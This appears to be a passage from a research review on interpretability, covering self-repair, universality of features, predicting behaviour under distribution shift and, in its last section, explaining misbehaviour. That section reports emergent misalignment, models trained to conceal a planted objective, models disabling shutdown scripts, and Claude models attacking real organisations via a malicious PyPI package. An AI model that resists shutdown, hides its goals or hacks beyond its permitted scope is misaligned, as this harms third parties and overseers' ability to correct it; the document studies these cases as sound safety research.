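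Self-repair can reverse a ranking of components. Suppose head A contributes 2.0 to the right answer's logit, and later layers make up for 90 per cent of the loss when A is deleted. Head B contributes 0.5, and nothing makes up for its loss. Deleting A lowers the logit by 0.2 and deleting B lowers it by 0.5, so an ablation study would rank B first, although A contributes four times as much in the intact network. Both sets of figures are correct, but the contributions measure what each head normally does, while the ablation results measure how much the network loses without it.

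Researchers can measure head A's normal contribution by deleting it while holding all later components at their original values. The network might never produce the resulting combination of activations by itself, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would behave if A were actually removed. To find out what the network depends on, researchers can delete A together with its backups. They need to know which heads are the backups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. Even 20 heads form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

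A backup head can have a stable role even though its activity changes when other heads are removed. It starts copying names only when the name movers are gone, but "copy the name if earlier heads haven't done so" describes its behaviour both before and after the removal. Such a conditional description has to be testable in advance, because adding a new condition after every surprising ablation would make any role look stable.

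### Parts that persist, and parts that recur

Components can form early in training and persist. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared before, an induction head helps predict "ley" when "Mr Durs" appears again. In transformers of many sizes, these heads appeared abruptly early in training, at about the same time as the models became much better at using earlier text.

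Other circuits keep their algorithm but change their components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked several circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens. Individual attention heads gained and lost roles, such as moving names to the output, but when one head stopped doing a job, another often started, and the overall algorithm stayed much the same. An explanation that names particular heads may therefore be out of date after further training, while a more abstract one still holds.

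Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Their companion paper reports that the meaning of a neuron's output also stays roughly the same when it is moved to most other layers. Labels for a base model's neurons may therefore be a good starting point for studying its fine-tuned versions.

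Separately trained networks share few neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. Across 100 million tokens, only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in each of the other models. Most of these universal neurons had clear interpretations, such as detecting a particular word or a token's position.

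Networks can share features without sharing neurons. Suppose two independent features vary by the same amount. In one network, each feature has its own neuron. In another, one neuron responds to their sum and the other to their difference. No neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, but a rotation converts either network's activations exactly into the other's. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of similarity by matching the features of different language models by when they fire, then comparing the geometry of the matched sets. The matched sets were much more similar than random pairings, particularly in the middle layers.

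This supports a weak form of universality, in which models learn related sets of features with similar relations between them. It doesn't show that models combine the features in the same way. Sun and Toneva's comparison, for example, suggests that GPT-2 and Pythia models find indirect objects by different methods. The low share of universal neurons doesn't contradict Cammarata, because a neuron could have one clear meaning in one network, such as "sports cars", while another network divides cars by manufacturer.

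### The same picture from a different inside

Kumar, Clune and colleagues doubt that ordinary training produces well-organised components in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs the pixel's colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the finished picture.

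The two networks' pictures of a skull look almost identical, so a behavioural test on every pixel would give them nearly the same score. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or make one eye wink without altering the rest of the skull. Changing weights in the trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it computes pieces of one regularity (such as the skull's symmetry) separately, and *entangled*, because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

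The comparison shows that a network can produce a perfect output without having orderly parts, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. Gradient descent trained the network to reproduce only one picture, so representing the mouth separately had no benefit, whereas a language model is trained on billions of sentences in which the same words and facts recur in new combinations. Visitors to Picbreeder also selected for pictures that changed in interesting ways, which probably favoured networks with a separately adjustable mouth. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have fractured representations too.

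### Are parts the wrong unit of explanation?

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus could feel pain with a very different nervous system. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974, arguing that coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common, so a law of economics about payments can't be restated as a law about metal or paper.

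Much of the evidence on neural networks fits this pattern. Different heads carry out the same step at different points in training, and backup heads carry it out when the original heads are damaged. Networks trained from different seeds have mostly different neurons but behave similarly. An explanation that names heads 9 and 10 fails wherever other heads carry out the step, even though those heads seem to do the same thing for the same reason. On this view, researchers should explain behaviour by the computation and treat the parts as incidental.

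One reply is that networks with different parts can still share a mechanism. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that people who claim multiple realisation often describe the psychological state coarsely and the brain finely. If they described pain as finely as the brain, an octopus's pain might also differ from a person's. Whether the clock and pizza networks realise one computation or two also depends on how finely we describe them. The argument also has less force when the question is about a particular model. If someone wants to know why this copy of GPT-2 small output "Mary", it doesn't matter that another network would have used other heads.

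Near-decomposability, an idea from Herbert Simon's 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*, offers a way to choose larger parts. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Simon's example is a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every minute and differences between rooms halve every hour. After ten minutes, a difference between cubicles has shrunk to 0.1 per cent of its original size, while a difference between rooms is still at 89 per cent. From then on, each room's average temperature is enough to predict how heat will flow between the rooms.

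In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups could form such a subsystem. Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so a given vector has the same effect on them whichever head in the group adds it. The group can therefore be a stable component even though the individual heads are not.

Researchers have to measure whether a whole network is nearly decomposable. McGrath and colleagues found that deleting one attention layer usually affected only a few later layers, which suggests that the layers are fairly loosely connected. The skull network trained by gradient descent suggests the opposite. Simon expected evolved systems to be nearly decomposable because they are built from stable intermediate forms. He compared this to a watchmaker who loses less work when interrupted if he finishes small subassemblies first. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so Simon's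 argument gives little reason to expect trained networks to be nearly decomposable.

An explanation may not need fixed physical parts, even large ones. On Woodward's account of causation, it needs variables whose relations keep holding when someone intervenes on them. For example, a gas has a stable relation between temperature and pressure even though its molecules keep moving. In the indirect-object task, a suitable variable is the combined contribution towards "Mary" from all the heads that copy names. Disabling the name movers greatly changes the contributions of individual heads but hardly affects the logit difference. A theory based on the combined contribution would therefore still describe the network after the damage, without the revision that a theory based on the name movers would need.

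Variables of this sort need the same restrictions as alignment maps. The sum of head outputs along a direction chosen in advance is a simple definition that an experiment could show to be wrong. If researchers raised the sum by the same amount through different heads and the model's answers changed by very different amounts, the sum would be the wrong variable.

Individual heads still matter to an engineer who wants to remove a network's ability to copy names, because some contribute nothing to the total until the others are removed.

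## Do mechanistic explanations predict behaviour that has not been tested?

Researchers usually build an explanation from behaviour they have already recorded, so matching that behaviour is weak evidence that the explanation is right. Suppose someone considers 1,000 false explanations, each with a 50% chance of matching any yes-or-no result. About one of them will match all ten results of an experiment by luck, but its chance of also matching the next ten is about 1 in 1,000. New inputs can also expose a flawed explanation. For example, testing on new names exposed a flaw in Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment map.

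Most tests of mechanistic explanations check predictions about what a network will do when someone changes its activations, but users change the prompt. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, argue that researchers who understand a model should be able to predict its answers under distribution shift, when the new inputs differ in kind from the old ones. A correct prediction doesn't prove the explanation behind it, because something inside a model can predict its behaviour without causing it.

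### Is the model still computing the right variable?

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used known mechanisms to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would make mistakes. They reasoned that a model that solves ordinary prompts by computing a certain variable is more likely to answer an unusual prompt correctly if it computes that variable there too.

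The researchers chose five tasks: identifying indirect objects, judging whether an item's price lies between two amounts, retrieving facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), and following instructions. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as the currency, the language of the names or the wording. The model's accuracy at identifying indirect objects fell from 98 to 71 per cent when they reworded the sentences.

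To find each variable, the team trained a linear alignment map with interchange interventions. For indirect objects, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and store the activations that encode the variable.
2. Patch them into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
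3. Measure how reliably the patched prompts give the answers that the algorithm implies.

If the answer to the new sentence is its second name, the patch should make the model answer each ordinary sentence with that sentence's second name. If this works on nine sentences out of ten, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly on the new prompt. The other method, *value probing*, takes less compute. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the same activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

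Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence, meaning the probabilities of the tokens it produced, and with correctness probes. Researchers train correctness probes on activations from examples of right and wrong answers, and those activations may play no causal role in the task. Huang and colleagues measured each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

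| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | over 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

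Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifted tests and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent.

The size of the advantage depends on how the output is scored. For prices in a different currency, counterfactual simulation reached 0.86 only when the researchers interpreted the whole output. A version that scored just the first few tokens got 0.62, no better than the baselines. Anyone who knows the algorithm for comparing prices can also work out the right answer and check the model against it. Predicting correctness is more useful when nobody has the answer or a simple way to find it, as with many exam questions. On ordinary MMLU questions, the model's confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, at 0.81 against 0.79. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions share little except their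 format, so the known mechanism explains only a small part of how the model answers them.

Prediction can also help to choose between explanations that pass the same interventions. When two locations do equally well under intervention, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that better predicts whether the model answers correctly. Activations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but this relation disappeared once that accuracy was close to perfect. Some activations in early layers strongly controlled the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

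The advantage carries over only partly to computer code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models whether programs were correct and predicted whether each yes-or-no verdict was right. They trained the predictors on programs in one programming language and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, value probing had an AUROC 0.09 higher than the model's confidence did and 0.04 higher than the best method that ignored causal roles. There was no consistent advantage for gpt-oss-20b, or when the programs came from a different benchmark. The gain came from reading the causally important activations and didn't require patching them into other prompts. This reverses Huang and colleagues' ranking of the two methods, although both studies found causally important activations useful for prediction.

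### Which rule did the network learn?

Training data can fit several rules that disagree elsewhere. The sequence "())(" has two opening and two closing brackets, but its third bracket closes one that was never open. It satisfies a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of each, but not a nesting rule, which also requires

o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j,

where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far.

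Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject bracket sequences, using only sequences that satisfied both rules or neither. All of them scored at least 99 per cent on new sequences of this kind, but they behaved differently on 1,000 sequences with equal counts but bad nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every one, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, roughly as the nesting rule implies. Another 18 judged these sequences by the first bracket alone, a shortcut that would have failed on the ordinary sequences.

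The researchers looked for signs of the rule in the networks' attention on ordinary sequences. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. They classed an attention head as hierarchical if its attention from the end of the sequence separated violations from other positions in at least 80 per cent of the relevant sequences. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the badly nested sequences. However, 32 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head, so the method did not identify them.

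A second experiment used 79 transformers trained to turn statements into questions. Their training data fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb", but only the second rule is grammatical. The first turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Attention heads that attended to the main verb on ordinary sentences predicted which networks would use the main-clause rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

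Looking inside the bracket networks wasn't always the best way to predict their behaviour. Li and colleagues compared predictions based on the attention heads with predictions based only on each network's depth, width and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights).

| Predictor | AUROC on a random selection of unseen networks | AUROC on networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
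|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone with records of many similar networks could predict the rule better without looking inside. The internal evidence helped when the settings were new.

The researchers tested whether the hierarchical heads implemented the nesting rule by making all heads attend equally to every earlier token. They distinguished *violation-detecting* heads, which attend to violations, from *sign-matching* heads, which attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation. Networks whose heads showed either pattern on the badly nested sequences were more likely to follow the nesting rule. Making attention uniform caused networks with violation-detecting heads to follow the rule less, but caused those with sign-matching heads to follow it more. Sign-matching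 heads were therefore associated with following the rule even though they interfered with it.

This reversal applies to heads classified by their behaviour on the badly nested sequences. The forecasts used heads classified on ordinary sequences, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads among these switched to attending to violations on the badly nested ones. Ablating the heads classified on ordinary sequences tended to reduce nesting, as expected if they support the rule. The question-forming networks are a simpler case of prediction without causation, because ablating their predictive heads changed the use of the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point on average.

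Ablation on ordinary inputs would also have been a poor guide to behaviour on the new ones. Flattening attention reduced the bracket networks' ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on ordinary and badly nested sequences were weakly correlated (0.24).

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. As a general law, this would conflict with these results. But they were predicting which of a single model's answers would be right, while Li and colleagues were predicting which of many networks had learned a rule. A by-product of learning the rule can identify the networks that learned it. Such a marker can help a developer choose between networks, but it doesn't show which part to repair. Finding one also took hundreds of comparable networks, and developers don't train hundreds of versions of a frontier model.

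### Can interpretation serve as a test?

An account of a model's internals might reveal a fault behind answers that look correct. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretation could then count as evaluation in its own right, provided its claims meet three standards:

- *Falsifiable*: unless an experiment could prove the claim wrong, developers can't rely on it to fix a known error.
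- *Reproducible*: repeated analyses find the same mechanism, and the interpretation still holds on other kinds of input. Detecting bad reasoning behind a plausible answer requires this.
- *Predictive*: the claim implies what the model will do in new conditions, so it can lead to failures that nobody has yet looked for.

Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a grammatical gender and the English sentence gives none, so the translation is valid. But did the model choose the masculine because the person is a doctor? Suppose one neuron determines whether it writes "el", and suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" then fit the data equally well. They differ on combinations that the data lack:

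| Person in the sentence | In the training data? | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Active | Active |
| Female nurse | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| Female doctor | No | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | No | Inactive | Active |

If the neuron is active for female doctors and inactive for male nurses, the model is basing gender on profession, and researchers could use the neuron to detect this bias in a single sentence. If the neuron is instead inactive for female doctors and active for male nurses, Lee and colleagues say, it only expresses the person's gender, and its role doesn't imply bias. Another part of the model could still be biased, however. The original sentence doesn't mention the doctor's sex, so if a neuron for men is active there, an earlier component may have inferred "man" from "doctor".

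Lee and colleagues extend the example by supposing that nobody has noticed gender bias in translation. Researchers might find that a model's representations of gender and profession are entangled, and write test sentences about female doctors before anyone reports an error. To make this a real prediction, the researchers would have to commit to a measure of entanglement, such as the angle between two subspaces, and say which errors it implies.

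They judge that none of four families of methods yet meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models, one of the four, are networks that first identify concepts chosen by experts and then use them to produce an answer.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
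| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These verdicts are too coarse, because the standards apply more to particular claims than to methods. For example, Li and colleagues' claim about hierarchical heads was based on attention patterns, but it could have been false, and it predicted the behaviour of held-out networks.

The "yes" for probes also needs qualifying. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled many continuations from different points in the solutions to separate near misses, which the model could still have corrected at every point they checked, from solutions that one step had ruined. In the larger model, a probe trained on whether final answers were right gave a ruined solution a higher score than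 a near miss 76 per cent of the time. A second probe, trained with different labels and a different design, did so only 40 per cent of the time. Both probes used the same activations, so what the activations appeared to show depended on how the researchers trained the probe.

### When simpler predictors do as well

Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance to credit a probe with using internal information only if it beat the best method without access to activations by at least 0.05 AUROC. The probe scored 0.81 on both models at predicting whether a final answer was right. A classifier that used eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger, so the probe's lead was smaller than the required margin.

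Locating the step that ruined a solution was less successful. In the smaller model, a probe trained to do this did not beat a rule based only on the solution's length in any of ten runs. The rule works because the step that ruins a solution usually comes late. The clearest success was a classifier that distinguished solutions ruined partway through from failures on problems that were beyond the model from the start. Its advantage was 0.055 in the larger model, which met the margin, and 0.049 in the smaller one, which did not, though the two results are practically the same.

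Feature dictionaries, such as those learned by sparse autoencoders, haven't reliably solved distribution shift. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary logistic regression on eight shifted datasets. The shifts included translating the text and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The sparse autoencoder probes often generalised worse. Both kinds of probe use a model's internals, so this result counts against the dictionaries and not against internal evidence in general.

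Probes sometimes beat simple text methods by a wide margin. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted what kinds of capability a request called for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, they were right 79 per cent of the time on the property the cues were meant to disguise, against about 62 per cent for classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences or sentence embeddings. The activations therefore contain more information about the request than those classifiers could extract from its text. The result leaves open whether the probes can predict what the model will do with the request, and whether they would beat a capable language model reading the same words.

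Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a much stronger competitor. They had AI agents search for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edit the prompts and measure what changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When an agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 responses.

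The researchers then gave another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading activations: a model that answers questions about them, a model that describes them in words, or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than the transcript alone, for either of the two models studied. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. The tools changed the agents' predictions, but irrelevant or misleading readings offset the helpful ones. The verbal descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

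This experiment didn't test full mechanistic explanations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because an agent that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. In an accompanying post, they add that most of the behaviours were simple mistakes, and that the tools might work better on more sophisticated behaviours. They still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive. This caution also matters when investigators explain misbehaviour after the fact.

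### Predicting which olympiad answers are robust

The task in a 2026 competition is to predict whether a model will still solve a problem after the problem is changed. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which is based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. For each item, entrants receive a difficult problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. Their program has to predict whether the model's success is robust. The correct label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of the changed versions.

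The changes include rewording the problem, renaming variables, adding irrelevant information and removing a premise so that the problem has no solution. The organisers write each solution as a short program whose inputs they can alter to make variants with known answers. In their trials, rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100 to 60 per cent, and renaming variables in another reduced Qwen3.5's from 60 to 20 per cent.

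The score is the share of test items that a program classifies correctly. The organisers planned to use 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, for about 240 items. They also planned a separate track for models below 10 billion parameters. The website for the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* describes a slightly different format, in which entrants pick the robust model from each pair.

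The organisers tried two baselines on a small sample of items from one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These early figures have uncertainties of about 8 and 10 percentage points. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

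Entrants don't have to explain anything, and they may use weights, activations, token probabilities or any "black-box statistics". The rules therefore appear to let a program reword each problem, run the model again and count how often the answer changes. A winning entry like this would be a good robustness test but would provide no evidence for mechanistic explanation.

### Comparing internal and behavioural predictors fairly

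Both predictors need the same information apart from access to the internals, and researchers should make the behavioural one as good as they can. Beating a predictor that counts words is weak evidence when a language model could read the whole transcript. If evaluators can normally rerun the model on altered prompts, the behavioural predictor should be able to do so too, but not on the exact test inputs, since that would give it the answers.

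A fair comparison should also give the two methods similar resources. Counterfactual simulation needs several extra runs for every prediction, whereas a correctness probe needs almost no extra computation but does need examples of wrong answers, which are hard to collect for a reliable model. Which method is better may therefore depend on how many wrong answers and how much computation the evaluator has available.

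Researchers should choose the new conditions before they tune either predictor and keep whole groups of cases out of training. For the bracket networks, training settings were the best predictor on a random selection of unseen networks but were nearly useless on unseen combinations of settings. Testing only on the random selection would not have shown the value of the internal evidence.

The useful question is often whether internals improve predictions when researchers combine them with text features. Subhnil and colleagues' probe fell short of their margin, but adding its score to the text features improved the predictions. To credit a gain to a known mechanism, they would also have to compare it with other internal evidence, as Campos and colleagues did by testing random subspaces of the same size.

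Finally, a predictor can achieve a good average result by separating hard problems from easy ones. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. A predictor that gives every program for the easy problem the same high score, and every program for the hard one the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20. Within each problem its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help anyone choose between programs for the same problem. Campos and colleagues found a similar pattern in predictors of program correctness, which transferred between benchmarks largely by identifying problems on which the model tends to fail and had limited ability to rank the programs for any one problem.

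## Can internal evidence explain why a model misbehaved?

When a model does something harmful, its developers usually want to know what led to the action in that run and what in training made the model respond that way. An explanation of the run may not identify the cause in training.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some proposed that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Training on those examples didn't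 cause the broader misbehaviour, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to produce it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reports the same effect after training on wrong answers in other subjects and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs. The effect also occurred in models without safety training, so fine-tuning doesn't cause it merely by erasing that training. These behavioural results didn't show whether the models had picked up many separate bad habits or changed in one general way.

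To find out, the OpenAI team compared activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions of a model on the same prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to express the activations as features.
2. They listed the features whose activity had increased most.
3. They steered the model with each of these features and measured how often its answers were misaligned.

Several of the features seemed to represent kinds of character. The most effective one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model better behaved. The feature could also distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the models' sampled answers showed any problem. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject,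 reversed the misalignment.

The steering results are good evidence for a general change, since many separate habits would be unlikely to respond to a single direction. They are weaker evidence that the change consists of adopting a persona, because the team found the feature in models that were already misaligned and chose it partly for its steering effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also checks whether random sets of the same size work as well, and whether the effect comes from persona or writing style. If the directions exist before fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour may be an easy change for training to make.

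*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open collection of training text for those most closely linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Such stories are a plausible source of the personas, but confirming this would require training a model without them.

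*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) develops a rival account, in which fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart, instead of just moving the assistant towards a worse one. To tell these possibilities apart, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in the voices of various characters exactly as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful, the collapse of the other characters couldn't be a necessary part of the cause.

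### Looking for an objective that somebody planted

People who investigate a real case of misbehaviour rarely learn whether their explanation was right. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by planting the cause themselves. They trained a model on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases and taught it to conceal this. The model also exploited biases that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just the habits that training had rewarded.

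Four teams who knew none of this had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success is weaker evidence for interpretability than is sometimes claimed. The data described the biases outright, and a team could have found them by searching for suspicious documents without examining any activations. Separating the contributions of the weights and the data would have required a team with only the weights and another with only the data, preferably several of each. Marks and colleagues later found that a behavioural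 method could also reveal the model's objective. The model had learned to conceal it when writing as the assistant, but did so less reliably when they had it write the user's side of the conversation.

Later benchmarks have been fairly discouraging for internal tools. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds, such as deferring to users' opinions or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well in isolation didn't improve the agent's results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studied models that use a fact but deny knowing it. Its most effective methods overall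 were also behavioural. They supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which often revealed the secret.

These benchmarks probably favour black-box tools somewhat. Benchmark creators can confirm that they planted a behaviour only if it appears in the model's outputs, so varied prompts have a good chance of triggering it too. A behaviour with a very rare trigger would be a harder test. For the behaviours in *AuditBench*, though, asking many different questions was a better use of the agent's effort than reading activations.

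### Why did the models avoid being shut down?

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their machine would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working. A model might do this because it values its own survival, or because the shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

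In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down while working on a set of problems. They needed very little interpretability work, and began by reading the reasoning the model wrote before acting. It described the problems as the main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. They then changed the prompt to state clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. The same instructions also stopped it in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

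If a strong drive for survival had caused the resistance, a sentence about priorities shouldn't have removed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that no such drive was the cause in these runs. It doesn't show that the models have no tendency to preserve themselves, because a weak tendency might give way to a clear instruction and still matter when instructions are vague. A model might also work out that it has to keep running to finish a particular task without caring about survival in general, and the DeepMind results fit that well.

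Ambiguity alone does not easily explain other results. Palisade Research tried increasingly explicit prompts, ending with one that required the model to allow the shutdown and gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script, even though that prompt seems unambiguous. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, found that results varied widely between models and changed when instructions were stronger and clearer. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. One would expect the reverse if uncertainty about priorities were the whole explanation.

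Researchers identified a cause in DeepMind's runs by changing the prompt, but the difference in behaviour between two apparently clear prompts remains unexplained. Internal evidence might help explain it. For example, researchers could check whether a model represents the shutdown rule as taking priority under one wording but not the other.

### Hacking real companies by mistake?

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The company found three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a secret called the flag. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

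In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get its simulated target to download a malicious package by publishing it on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It succeeded in publishing the package after more than a thousand actions, including a search for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

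Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before each action) that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

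The transcript fits two explanations. Mythos 5 may have attacked because it mistakenly believed everything was simulated. Or it may have been going to attack anyway and used the talk of simulation as a justification.

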